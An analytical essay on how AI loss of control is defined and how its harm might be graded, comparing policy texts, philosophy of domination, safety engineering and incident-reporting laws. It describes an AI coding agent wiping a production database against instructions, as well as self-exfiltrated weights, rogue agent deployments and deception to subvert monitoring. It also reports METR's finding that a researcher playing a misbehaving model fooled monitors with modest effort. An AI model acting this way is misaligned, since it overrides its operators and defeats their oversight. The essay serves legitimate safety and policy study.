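# Defining and Grading the Harm in AI Loss-of-Control Scenarios

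## What does loss of control mean, and why is its harm hard to count?

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ, mainly over whether the loss must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe how the term spread through public policy in 2025. California included it in a statute on incidents that AI developers must report, two United States senators included it in a bill, and European guidance for developers of the most capable models listed it alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

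Loss of control is hard to rank against other risks because its damage might be nil or total. The harm from an epidemic can be counted in deaths, and the harm from a cyberattack in repair costs and lost business. An AI system that runs on a server its developers cannot reach may have hurt nobody and cost nothing. Yet some experts think such a situation could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others find that implausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

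### Threat models and the two halves of risk

A threat model is a structured account of how something bad could come about. It has an actor, who or what sets events going; a pathway, the steps that lead on from there; and an endpoint, the event at which the analyst declares that the harm has occurred. Take a terrorist group that means to release a pathogen and uses a chatbot for advice. The group is the actor, the pathway runs through obtaining, producing and releasing the agent, and the endpoint is people falling ill. Analysts may argue for years about how much the chatbot helps, but hardly anyone argues about the endpoint. (The drafters of the European guidance, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, prefer the name "risk modelling", since "threat modelling" has a meaning of its own in cybersecurity.)

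The terrorist case is misuse because a person causes harm on purpose, using the AI system as a tool. In a typical loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself is the actor, and nobody intended the result. The Code's glossary reflects this in its entry on insider threats, which lists AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Some cases don't fit this distinction neatly. The Safety Report acknowledges that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or conviction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes accidental cases with no adversary, such as many AI systems interacting faster than any person can follow.

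Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The simplest measure multiplies the two, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts as much as a 10% chance of losing $100 million. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to gauge the likelihood and severity of four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The severity of harm from a pathogen can at least be measured in a unit, but for loss of control both likelihood and severity are in doubt.

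One way around the difficulty of counting harm is to consider only the worst case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a five percent probability of the worst scenario should make loss of control a security priority. That may well be right, but it doesn't help decide whether one incident was worse than another, or how a mild loss of control compares with a serious data theft.

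### From cause to consequence

Several steps lie between a flaw in an AI system and damage in the world. The first is a cause, and the one most often suspected is misalignment, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Stix and colleagues add plain malfunctions, which they expect to occur occasionally even if someone solves the alignment problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) adds human choices: people may deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or gradually hand over economic and political influence to AI.

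According to the Safety Report, a cause leads to loss of control only if three further conditions are met. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, such as evading oversight or carrying out long plans; it must have a propensity to use them that way; and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. (The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed only capabilities and their use as key requirements.) Control is then lost when people try to correct or stop the system and fail, or do not know that there is anything to stop. Any consequences come after the loss of control. The system may disrupt a power grid, or it may do nothing of note.

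That last step should be treated separately in the chain. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the Safety Reports, states that an irreversible loss of control over some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Gruetzemacher agrees, but expects even the non-catastrophic cases to leave humanity with a worse future than it could have had.

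An analyst can place the endpoint at any link of this chain, and the choice changes both halves of the risk. Write $L$ for the loss of control and $D$ for damage that follows from it. The probability that both happen is

$$P(L \text{ and } D) = P(L) \times P(D \mid L),$$

where $P(D \mid L)$ is the chance of damage once control has gone. This can never exceed $P(L)$. An earlier endpoint is therefore at least as likely as a later one, and usually likelier, but it is also further from anything that a person could count.

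Suppose a class of systems has a 10% chance of escaping control in a given period, and one in twenty escapes does $10 billion of damage. An analyst who uses the damage as her endpoint records a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. If she uses the escape instead, she records a 10% chance of an event with no dollar value attached. She can assign one by averaging the damage across all escapes, which gives $500 million per escape and the same expected loss of $50 million. As long as she can estimate that average, the choice of endpoint doesn't change the result. The choice matters if an escape is bad apart from its consequences, or if nobody can estimate those consequences. In the second case, using the escape as the endpoint has an advantage, because analysts can observe at least some escapes before the damage occurs.

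Safety engineers use the term "hazard" for a state or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Much of the disagreement about grading is about whether loss of control is a hazard, like a gas leak, or a harm, like the explosion it can cause.

### Five definitions side by side

Older industries have no agreed definition of "loss of control" that AI researchers could borrow. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path in aviation, a skid in the car industry, and either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source in the nuclear sector. The missing source is the closest parallel to an AI system that has escaped human control, because regulators treat it as an incident before anyone has fallen ill.

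Within AI, the Code has the broadest wording of the texts written by large expert consultations. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible origins, including misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking. The loss-of-control entry specifies no consequence, whereas the entries on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all point to an attack, an accident or a distortion of what people believe, so a reader knows roughly what to count. The loss-of-control entry also has no condition about recovery. The Code mentions irreversibility elsewhere, as one of several features that can contribute to any systemic risk.

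The Safety Report's definition is much narrower, and it changed between editions. The 2025 edition required AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this didn't settle whether a case counts if recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition includes such cases, since it requires regaining control to be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher adopts this version for his work on emergency response, because the costly cases call for a response plan, while the impossible ones can only be prevented. He also likes that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential dangers.

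That second virtue is a drawback for grading, because a definition that covers only catastrophes leaves out the lower end of the scale. The phrase "extremely costly" also requires a measure of cost, which the Safety Report does not provide.

The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, appeared five months after the 2026 Safety Report but still uses the older phrase about no clear path. Its scope is wider in another way, because it covers both AI systems that actively undermine control and societies that passively cede it. The Safety Report's section on loss of control covers the active kind and leaves over-reliance on AI largely to a different chapter.

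*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to keep an autonomous, general-purpose AI within adequate limits, with results that nobody intended and that could be catastrophic. Oversight, which means knowing what a system does and being able to judge it, differs from control, which means being able to change or stop it. A driver whose brakes have failed has plenty of oversight but little control, and a company has control without oversight when it forgets about a program on one of its servers. RAND's definition is unusual in including consequences, so it would exclude a system that ran unnoticed and affected nothing.

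The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system does any one of seven things: acts contrary to instructions, departs from its operators' rules, alters safety constraints without authorisation, exceeds its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. Only the last requires harm. The Department of Energy would collect data on how likely such incidents are, and attempts count as well as successes, but the bill contains no scale for how bad they are.

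The table compares the five on the points where they diverge. Its last column anticipates a test case.

| Definition | What has to fail | Must control be beyond recovery? | Does it reach present systems? | A coding agent wipes a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Control: directing, modifying or shutting down | No | Yes, on a plain reading | Counts |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Control, by anyone | Yes, or extremely costly to regain | No; hypothetical scenarios | Does not count |
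| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | Human control | Yes; no clear path back | No; capabilities judged insufficient | Does not count |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight, with consequences | Not specified | Mainly future failures | Arguable |
| U.S. Senate bill | Compliance with instructions, rules, scope or oversight | No | Yes | Counts |

### The wiped database

Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, which deleted an entire production database, the live data a business depends on, despite explicit instructions to make no changes. They argue that this is loss of control under the Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report, because regaining control was simple. They used the report's 2025 edition, but the 2026 wording leads to the same conclusion. The 2026 edition also classes today's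 unintended behaviour separately, under "reliability challenges".

The other definitions also disagree about this case. The Senate bill covers it under its first alternative, since the agent acted contrary to instructions. The Singapore Consensus excludes it. RAND's definition may or may not cover it, depending on whether a coding agent is autonomous and general-purpose enough and whether one firm's lost data is the sort of consequence the definition was meant to include. The Institute for Security and Technology's test is whether the operator can still "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes, so the answer might depend on whether the firm had kept a backup.

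A fair objection to this reading of the Code is that it makes "loss of control" describe nothing new. No language model has ever followed instructions without fail, so if one act of disobedience is enough, people have been losing control of AI systems since the first chatbots. A defender of the Code could answer that it accounts for severity elsewhere, because a systemic risk must by definition have a significant impact on the Union market, and one company's lost data hardly would. That seems the better reading, but it means that the definition of loss of control identifies a kind of event and leaves its severity entirely to another test.

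The case also shows that an AI system can cause real damage without a lasting loss of control. The reverse is possible too. If a system copied itself to an unknown server and sat there idle, that would be an unresolved loss of control with no damage. A tally of the year's incidents by money lost would include the database but miss the idle copy. Someone using the Safety Report's definition would leave out the database and, if recovery looked impossible, rank the copy as the most important event of the year.

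This is why the number of past cases is in dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, unlike evidence of malicious use. In the same text, it lists seven warning signs, from deception to unauthorised acquisition of resources, and says that all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or live products. Both claims can be true, because a warning sign is not itself a loss of control, but no one can count casualties from warning signs. The confusion has practical consequences. Stix and colleagues worry about false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control, and about missing the early signs of real cases. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

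### Where the endpoint could go

Four possible endpoints follow from the chain and the definitions. The first in logical order, though not always the first to happen, is an irreversible loss of oversight, in which people can no longer tell what a system is doing or intervene in it, and cannot regain the ability to do so. This endpoint is closest to the definitions in the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Its weakness is that calling a loss "irreversible" is a forecast, because while people are still trying to regain control, nobody can be sure that they will fail.

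Undetected persistent operation is an endpoint that is easier to meet. A system meets it by running for days or months without the knowledge of those responsible for it, even if they could switch it off within minutes of finding out. Duration is a natural measure of this endpoint, but investigators can count only the episodes that someone eventually discovers, so any tally is a minimum.

A third possibility is to wait until the system controls significant resources, such as money, computing power or access to infrastructure. These are measurable, and they affect what the system could do next. But possessing them is only weak evidence that humans have lost control. The Singapore Consensus cites existing projects in which AI agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and an agent may hold funds with its owner's approval.

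The last of the four is physical or economic damage, counted in deaths, injuries or dollars. It is the only one measured in the same units as the harm from a pandemic or a cyberattack, so it is easy to compare with harm from misuse. But it also occurs last, and in the scenarios that worry researchers most, it may be too late to intervene by the time there is damage to measure.

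## Is losing control a harm in itself or only through its consequences?

Two of the four endpoints, irreversible loss of oversight and undetected operation, can occur without any damage. Anyone who counts one of them as the harm has to explain why it is harmful. On the intrinsic view, losing control of an AI system is bad in itself, as pain is. On the instrumental view, it is bad only because of what it might lead to, just as an unlocked door is bad only because a burglar might come in.

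Published lists of AI harms don't reveal whether their compilers consider losing control a harm in itself or only through its consequences, because people in the field use "harm" loosely. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points to a Microsoft classification that includes "inadequate fail-safes" among AI harms, although these matter only because the machine might fail. It also points to a 2023 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch that lists security breaches alongside monetary loss.

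### The case for a harm in itself

Francesca Gomez, a former risk manager who founded the safety organisation Wiser Human, has defended the view that losing control is a harm in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) reports her claim from October 2025 that loss of control belongs alongside financial loss and loss of life. By its account, she regards loss of control as a psychological harm that people should prevent regardless of its other consequences. In *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, a talk on choosing what to study in AI control, she makes identifying hazards the first step but doesn't include loss of control among them.

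People can suffer from knowing that they are at the mercy of something they can't stop. But if a system runs out of control undetected for a year, nobody feels that distress. The distress is also a consequence of losing control, though a very immediate one. The view that losing control is a harm in itself therefore requires a harm that people can undergo without noticing it.

In political philosophy, Philip Pettit, the main contemporary theorist of republicanism (the tradition, not the American party), argues that you are unfree if somebody else could interfere with you whenever they liked, even if they never do. He calls this condition domination. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power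 is arbitrary when its holder doesn't have to take account of the interests of the people under it, as they themselves judge those interests. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates the idea with a bridled horse that goes where it wants, but only for as long as its rider allows.

Pettit holds that a government can restrict people by law without dominating them if they can effectively contest the law. Sparrow adds that the ultimate check is the citizens' capacity to overthrow their rulers. People would lack that check against an AI system far more intelligent than they are. Sparrow argues against the hope that such a system would be safe as long as it was friendly. He compares people living under it to the pets of kind owners, who may roam the house freely but only as long as their owners allow it. Even a guarantee that the system would never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy him,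 because it still could if it wanted to.

Put as an argument about loss of control, the reasoning goes like this:

1. It harms people to be subject to a power that can interfere in their choices at will and that they cannot check.
2. An AI system that people cannot direct, correct or stop, and that is able to interfere in their choices, has that kind of power over them.
3. So losing control of such a system harms people, whatever it goes on to do.

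The argument doesn't cover every loss of control. Premise 2 applies only to systems that can affect people's lives, so a copy that sits idle on an unknown server and can't affect anybody doesn't dominate anybody. It also applies only to agents. A river in flood can ruin a farmer who can't stop it, but it doesn't dominate her, because it has no will to which she is subject. Pettit's later wording, which Luck quotes, makes domination depend on an ability to interfere "intentionally". An AI system with goals of its own might meet that condition, but a malfunctioning one, or a group of automated systems that react to each other faster than people can follow, probably wouldn't.

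### Three things people could lose

The word "control" also covers several losses that may not be equally bad. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three. Domination, as Bales defines it, is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, including their capacity to get food and shelter and form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

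People could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines AI systems that leave most of Earth's resources to humans and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The people on Earth might flourish and run their own affairs, yet have no say in most of what happened from then on.

Bales mostly leaves open whether any of this is bad, remarking that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. But his distinctions show how much a defender of the intrinsic view has to establish. Incapacitation is a harm on any account, since a person who can't get food is worse off. Domination is the clearest candidate for a harm in itself, because it can exist while daily life carries on as before. Disenfranchisement could be a harm in either sense. Someone might value humanity's having a say for its own sake, or because it gives some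 protection against extinction, since, as Bales points out, people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions.

He also points out that AI systems can gain power without people losing any, if power means the ability to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful in this sense, and so do the patients. Domination is different, because one party's power is the other's subjection. An escaped system that grows more capable therefore hasn't disempowered anyone by that fact alone, although it may do so through how it acquires or uses its resources.

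### Why safety engineers call it a hazard

Safety engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards. It is based on Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, in which a controller (a person, a program or an organisation) is responsible for keeping a process within safe limits. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

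An STPA analysis has four steps. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back. Third, they identify how each command could be unsafe, which includes not giving it, giving it when it isn't called for, giving it at the wrong moment, or keeping it up for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen. For a command to shut down an AI system, Barrett and colleagues consider that the operator's understanding of the system may be out of date, or that the system may comply only when the command suits its goals. They expect timing to be especially difficult because AI can act much faster than people.

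The first step distinguishes losses from hazards. Barrett and colleagues take their definitions of both from the *STPA Handbook* (2018) by Leveson and John Thomas. A loss is any harm, damage or cost that is unacceptable to the system's stakeholders. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Two airliners flying too close together are in a hazardous state, even if the pilots see each other in time to prevent a loss.

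Loss of control over an AI system fits that description well. It is a state of the system, it is something engineers can try to prevent, and whether it ends in damage depends on circumstances such as what the system is connected to. The argument behind the engineers' practice has three premises of its own:

1. A harm is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable for its own sake, such as death, injury or ruin.
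2. People can lose control of an AI system and regain it, or never regain it, without any such outcome.
3. What makes losing control matter is that it can lead to such outcomes.
4. So loss of control is a hazard, and its badness depends on what it is likely to lead to.

Defenders of the intrinsic view will reject premise 1, or at least its list of examples, and STPA allows this because it lets stakeholders decide what is unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues name authoritarian control as a possible loss, along with economic collapse and extinction, and people can live under an authoritarian government without anyone being injured or ruined. If subjection to a human ruler can count as a loss, subjection to an AI system presumably can too.

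A company could list "we can no longer stop the system" as a loss in its own right. Its analysts would then have to look for hazards that arise earlier, such as software permissions that nobody monitors. That would be a legitimate use of the method, but the analysts would no longer have to ask which surroundings would turn a loss of control into something worse.

It seems better to distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to shape the world as people want. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers often blur the two and assume, without much explanation, that one leads to the other. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people might keep even if they didn't directly control every AI system. On this view, an escaped system is a hazard, while humanity suffers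 a loss when it can no longer set its own course. Much of the apparent disagreement between Gomez and the engineers may come from using the same phrase for both.

### Two towns with the same water

Two invented cases can isolate the remaining disagreement. Two towns of 50,000 people each have an AI system that runs the water supply, sets prices and pressure, and can cut off any household. Over ten years, both systems make identical decisions, and both towns have clean water and the same bills. In Alton, engineers could have overridden the system within minutes, although they never needed to. In Belford, an update in the first year disabled the override. The system there would have ignored any attempt to stop it, but nobody tried to or knew that the override no longer worked.

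A defender of the instrumental view can say that Belford was worse off than Alton because it ran a greater risk, and that it was lucky in the way a drunk driver who gets home safely is lucky. Suppose each system had a 1% chance per year of a serious error, which would cost $100 million if nobody could correct it and $10 million if somebody could. The expected cost was then $1 million a year in Belford and $100,000 in Alton, a difference of $9 million over the decade.

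Now suppose that neither system could have made an error. The expected harm is then equal, so on the instrumental view Belford was no worse off than Alton. The psychological harm Gomez describes is also absent, because Belford's residents never found out. On Pettit's theory the towns still differ, provided that the system is the sort of thing that can have a will, because Belford's residents, unlike Alton's, had water only as long as the system chose to supply it.

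Many people will feel that Belford is still worse off. This is some evidence for the intrinsic view, though weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever dealt with a powerful system that was certain not to go wrong, so the instinct to keep control may simply be a sound response to risk that persists even when we assume there is no risk. The example doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that the two views differ most about systems known to be safe, while for any system people are likely to encounter soon, both give reason to prefer Alton.

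### What if the system governs well?

If only outcomes matter, as the instrumental view holds, then losing control to a system that governs better than people do would not be a harm and might even be good. Some writers accept this awkward implication. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a commentary on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which warns of a slow erosion of human influence. The commentary includes the argument that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on every count. If so, refusing to hand over decisions to it could be a grave mistake.

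Luck reaches a milder conclusion through two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and humanity decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. In the first, the attack goes ahead because the AI can never act against human interests, while in the second the AI can do so and prevents the slaughter. Luck argues that the second AI is clearly the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity. He infers that people should want as much freedom as they can have while somebody is still able to stop them for the right reasons. In a parallel case, the philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some degree, and that removing this power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

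This counts against Sparrow's claim that people should never want a friendly superintelligence to exist, but it doesn't refute the view that losing control is a harm in itself. A surgeon's incision is a harm even when the operation saves the patient's life. Similarly, domination could be bad in itself and still worth accepting for something better. Luck writes of weighing interference against "the cost of compromising our freedom", and there would be nothing to weigh if losing freedom did no harm. Bales, in a footnote, likewise treats domination that happens to benefit people as a harm that other benefits may outweigh. Luck isn't confident, however, that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to hold such power.

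Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, objects to the assumption that as much control as possible is always good. Self-control is usually good, but control over other persons is ethically problematic and, at the extreme, slavery. He therefore asks when complete control over robots and AI would be unambiguously good, and when there would be something wrong with wanting it. According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is desirable.

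Nyholm's point is strongest if some AI systems are, or come to resemble, persons, which is a large assumption. Losing control of such a system could harm people but also end a wrong done to the system. Even if no AI system is like a person, the point corrects a careless form of the intrinsic view, on which every reduction in human control is a harm. Vacek's compromise fits Pettit's theory rather well, since people need an effective check on a system to avoid being dominated, and they can have one without dictating everything the system does.

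### Catastrophe without casualties

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord give a different reason for taking a loss of control seriously even if it kills no one at the time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Bales quotes, Bostrom counts extinction as an existential risk, along with other events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life from Earth for desirable development. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) likewise defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On these definitions, if AI systems took permanent control of the future and directed it toward an outcome with little value, the catastrophe would occur when they took control, even if everyone were still alive.

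This reasoning is instrumental, with a very long horizon. It can look like the intrinsic view because the disaster happens at the moment of losing control, but the event is terrible because of everything that will now never happen. The word "desirable" matters too. If the systems in charge went on to build a civilisation as good as any that humans could have built, then on this definition potential might have passed to them without being destroyed. In Bales's galaxy, whether the people on their one prosperous planet have lived through an existential catastrophe therefore depends largely on what the AI systems are doing with all the other planets. Pettit's theory gives a different answer, because its test is whether the people on Earth could resist if the systems turned on them.

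The two accounts also differ on duration. Domination is a harm for as long as it lasts, even if that is a week, while lost potential requires the change to be permanent or nearly so. A temporary loss of control might still reduce option value, the value of keeping choices open. Most incidents so far, such as the coding agent that wiped a database, involved neither harm, since the agent held no lasting power and did not close off anyone's future.

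### What each view commits a severity scale to

A scale can include both views in one formula. Let $L$ be the loss of control, as before, and let $H$ be the amount of harm that follows, in dollars for convenience. The severity score is

$$S = w\,u + \mathbb{E}[H \mid L].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[H \mid L]$ is the expected harm once control is lost, $u$ measures how much unchecked power the system has over how many people and for how long, and $w$ is the weight given to each unit of that power. The instrumental view sets $w$ to zero, while the intrinsic view makes it positive, so that a system that dominates people gets a positive harm score even if it is certain to do no damage. Luck notes that for Pettit non-domination comes in degrees "both of intensity and extent", so $u$ can vary, and the intrinsic view doesn't require treating every loss of control as equally grave.

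It is hard to estimate $w$. If each resident of Belford suffers $100 worth of domination a year, the total over ten years is $50 million, far more than the $9 million difference in risk between the towns. At $1 a year, the total is $500,000 and hardly matters. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to keep an override, but the answers would probably include their fear that something would go wrong, which the second term already covers.

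Setting $w$ to zero avoids this problem, but someone must then decide whether to score what happened or what might have happened. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents in thirteen categories of harm, and its lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm in that category. An escaped system that people found and deleted before it touched anything would be rated "Negligible" in every category, unless reports mentioned, say, psychological harm. That is a reasonable record of the damage, but it would treat Belford's lucky decade as equal to Alton's safe one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, also uses economic consequences as a yardstick, but it considers persistence alongside severity, so a scorer has to consider more than the amount of damage.

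Someone who holds the instrumental view may still give points for the loss of control itself, as a stand-in for consequences that nobody can estimate. The resulting score looks the same as one with a positive $w$. But if investigators later establish that the system could never have hurt anyone, the stand-in points should fall to zero, whereas points for domination should remain as long as the system had power over people. If a scale's designers haven't decided which of the two they mean, they can also count the same danger twice, once as points for losing control and again as expected damage.

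## Is unsanctioned AI operation a harm before any damage occurs?

A severity scale that gives points for loss of control must define the event that earns them, and unsanctioned operation is one candidate. Suppose a company finds that some of its AI agents have spent a week running on its own servers, doing work that nobody assigned. They have broken nothing and sent nothing outside the company. An analyst who counts unsanctioned operation as the harm would say that it occurred as soon as the agents began this work, while one who requires damage would say that no harm occurred.

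### Rogue deployments

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The definition doesn't mention damage or what the agents are doing.

It's not obvious whether a deployment must be both unknown and unauthorised to count as rogue, but lack of permission seems the better test. If a rogue deployment had to be unknown, it would stop being rogue as soon as somebody found it, even if nobody could then switch it off. METR can't mean that, because it also considers whether a rogue deployment could survive an attempt to shut it down, and people only try to shut down deployments they know about. Secrecy is one of the things that can make an unauthorised deployment worse.

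METR grades rogue deployments by their robustness, or how well they would withstand the company's countermeasures. From weakest to strongest, these are routine monitoring, an active investigation, and a high-priority effort to shut the deployment down. A deployment can survive an investigation by staying hidden, but to survive a determined shutdown effort it has to keep running after everyone knows about it. Analysts can use these levels to rank deployments that have done no damage, based on how much effort people would need to find and stop the agents.

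Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority shutdown effort.

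The evidence on routine monitoring was less reassuring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent's equivalent of those notes is its written reasoning, which METR found the most advanced models still relied on for hard tasks. METR judged that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, which were also noticeably worse at stealth than at engineering.

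This finding concerns what agents could have done, not an actual rogue deployment. It also dates quickly, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has separate terms for events with and without damage. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms, including a near miss.

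Perset and Aranda count an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. If the agents used up $40,000 of computing time that the company needed for something else, the week of unsanctioned work was arguably already an incident, though it looks like a hazard. Almost every rogue deployment uses somebody's computers, so whether it counts as a hazard or an incident could depend on the cost of the computing.

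The "serious" grades are more useful here. A serious incident involves a death, a serious violation of rights, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident is a disaster if it also disrupts a community or society in a way that may test or exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

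A hazard's grade therefore depends on the worst outcome it could plausibly have, regardless of how likely or preventable that outcome is. An agent that an engineer could stop in five minutes and one that could outlast a company-wide search would both be serious hazards if each could plausibly kill someone. METR's robustness levels could distinguish between them. OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm, but the definitions include it only in the clause on infrastructure.

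### California's two tests

Legislators have had to decide which of these events a company must report. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) regulates developers of the largest AI models and contains two tests with different endpoints.

The test for "catastrophic risk" requires a toll. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

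- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

Evading control is thus one route to a catastrophe under the Act, and doesn't amount to one by itself.

The second test determines which "critical safety incidents" developers must report. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must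 occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The two tests are connected because deception counts only if it makes mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss more likely, though it need not have caused any casualties itself. An agent that lies about having finished its work would normally fall outside the definition, while one that stops its monitors from observing it so that it can keep running might fall within it.

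This definition of a critical safety incident produces some odd results. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server over a connection that somebody left unsecured, and the copy then sits idle. On a plain reading, this isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody is hurt or deceived. Neither is a loss of control that destroys $900 million of property without injuring anyone. But if the model's actions break one person's arm, the developer has to report it.

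An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis records amendments that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", so incidents in those categories count only once harm has occurred.

Illinois has adopted both tests almost word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed the act into law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical too.

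The main difference between the two states' reporting rules is the deadline. California gives a developer 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident, while Illinois gives it 72 hours after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Illinois wording matters most for deception, because a company may suspect for weeks that a model is subverting its monitoring before it can prove anything.

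### Europe's deadlines

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report.

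The five-day category includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the glossary defines as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The definition does not require anyone to be worse off. A signatory of the Code must therefore report the idle copy within five days, even though a Californian developer could leave it unreported.

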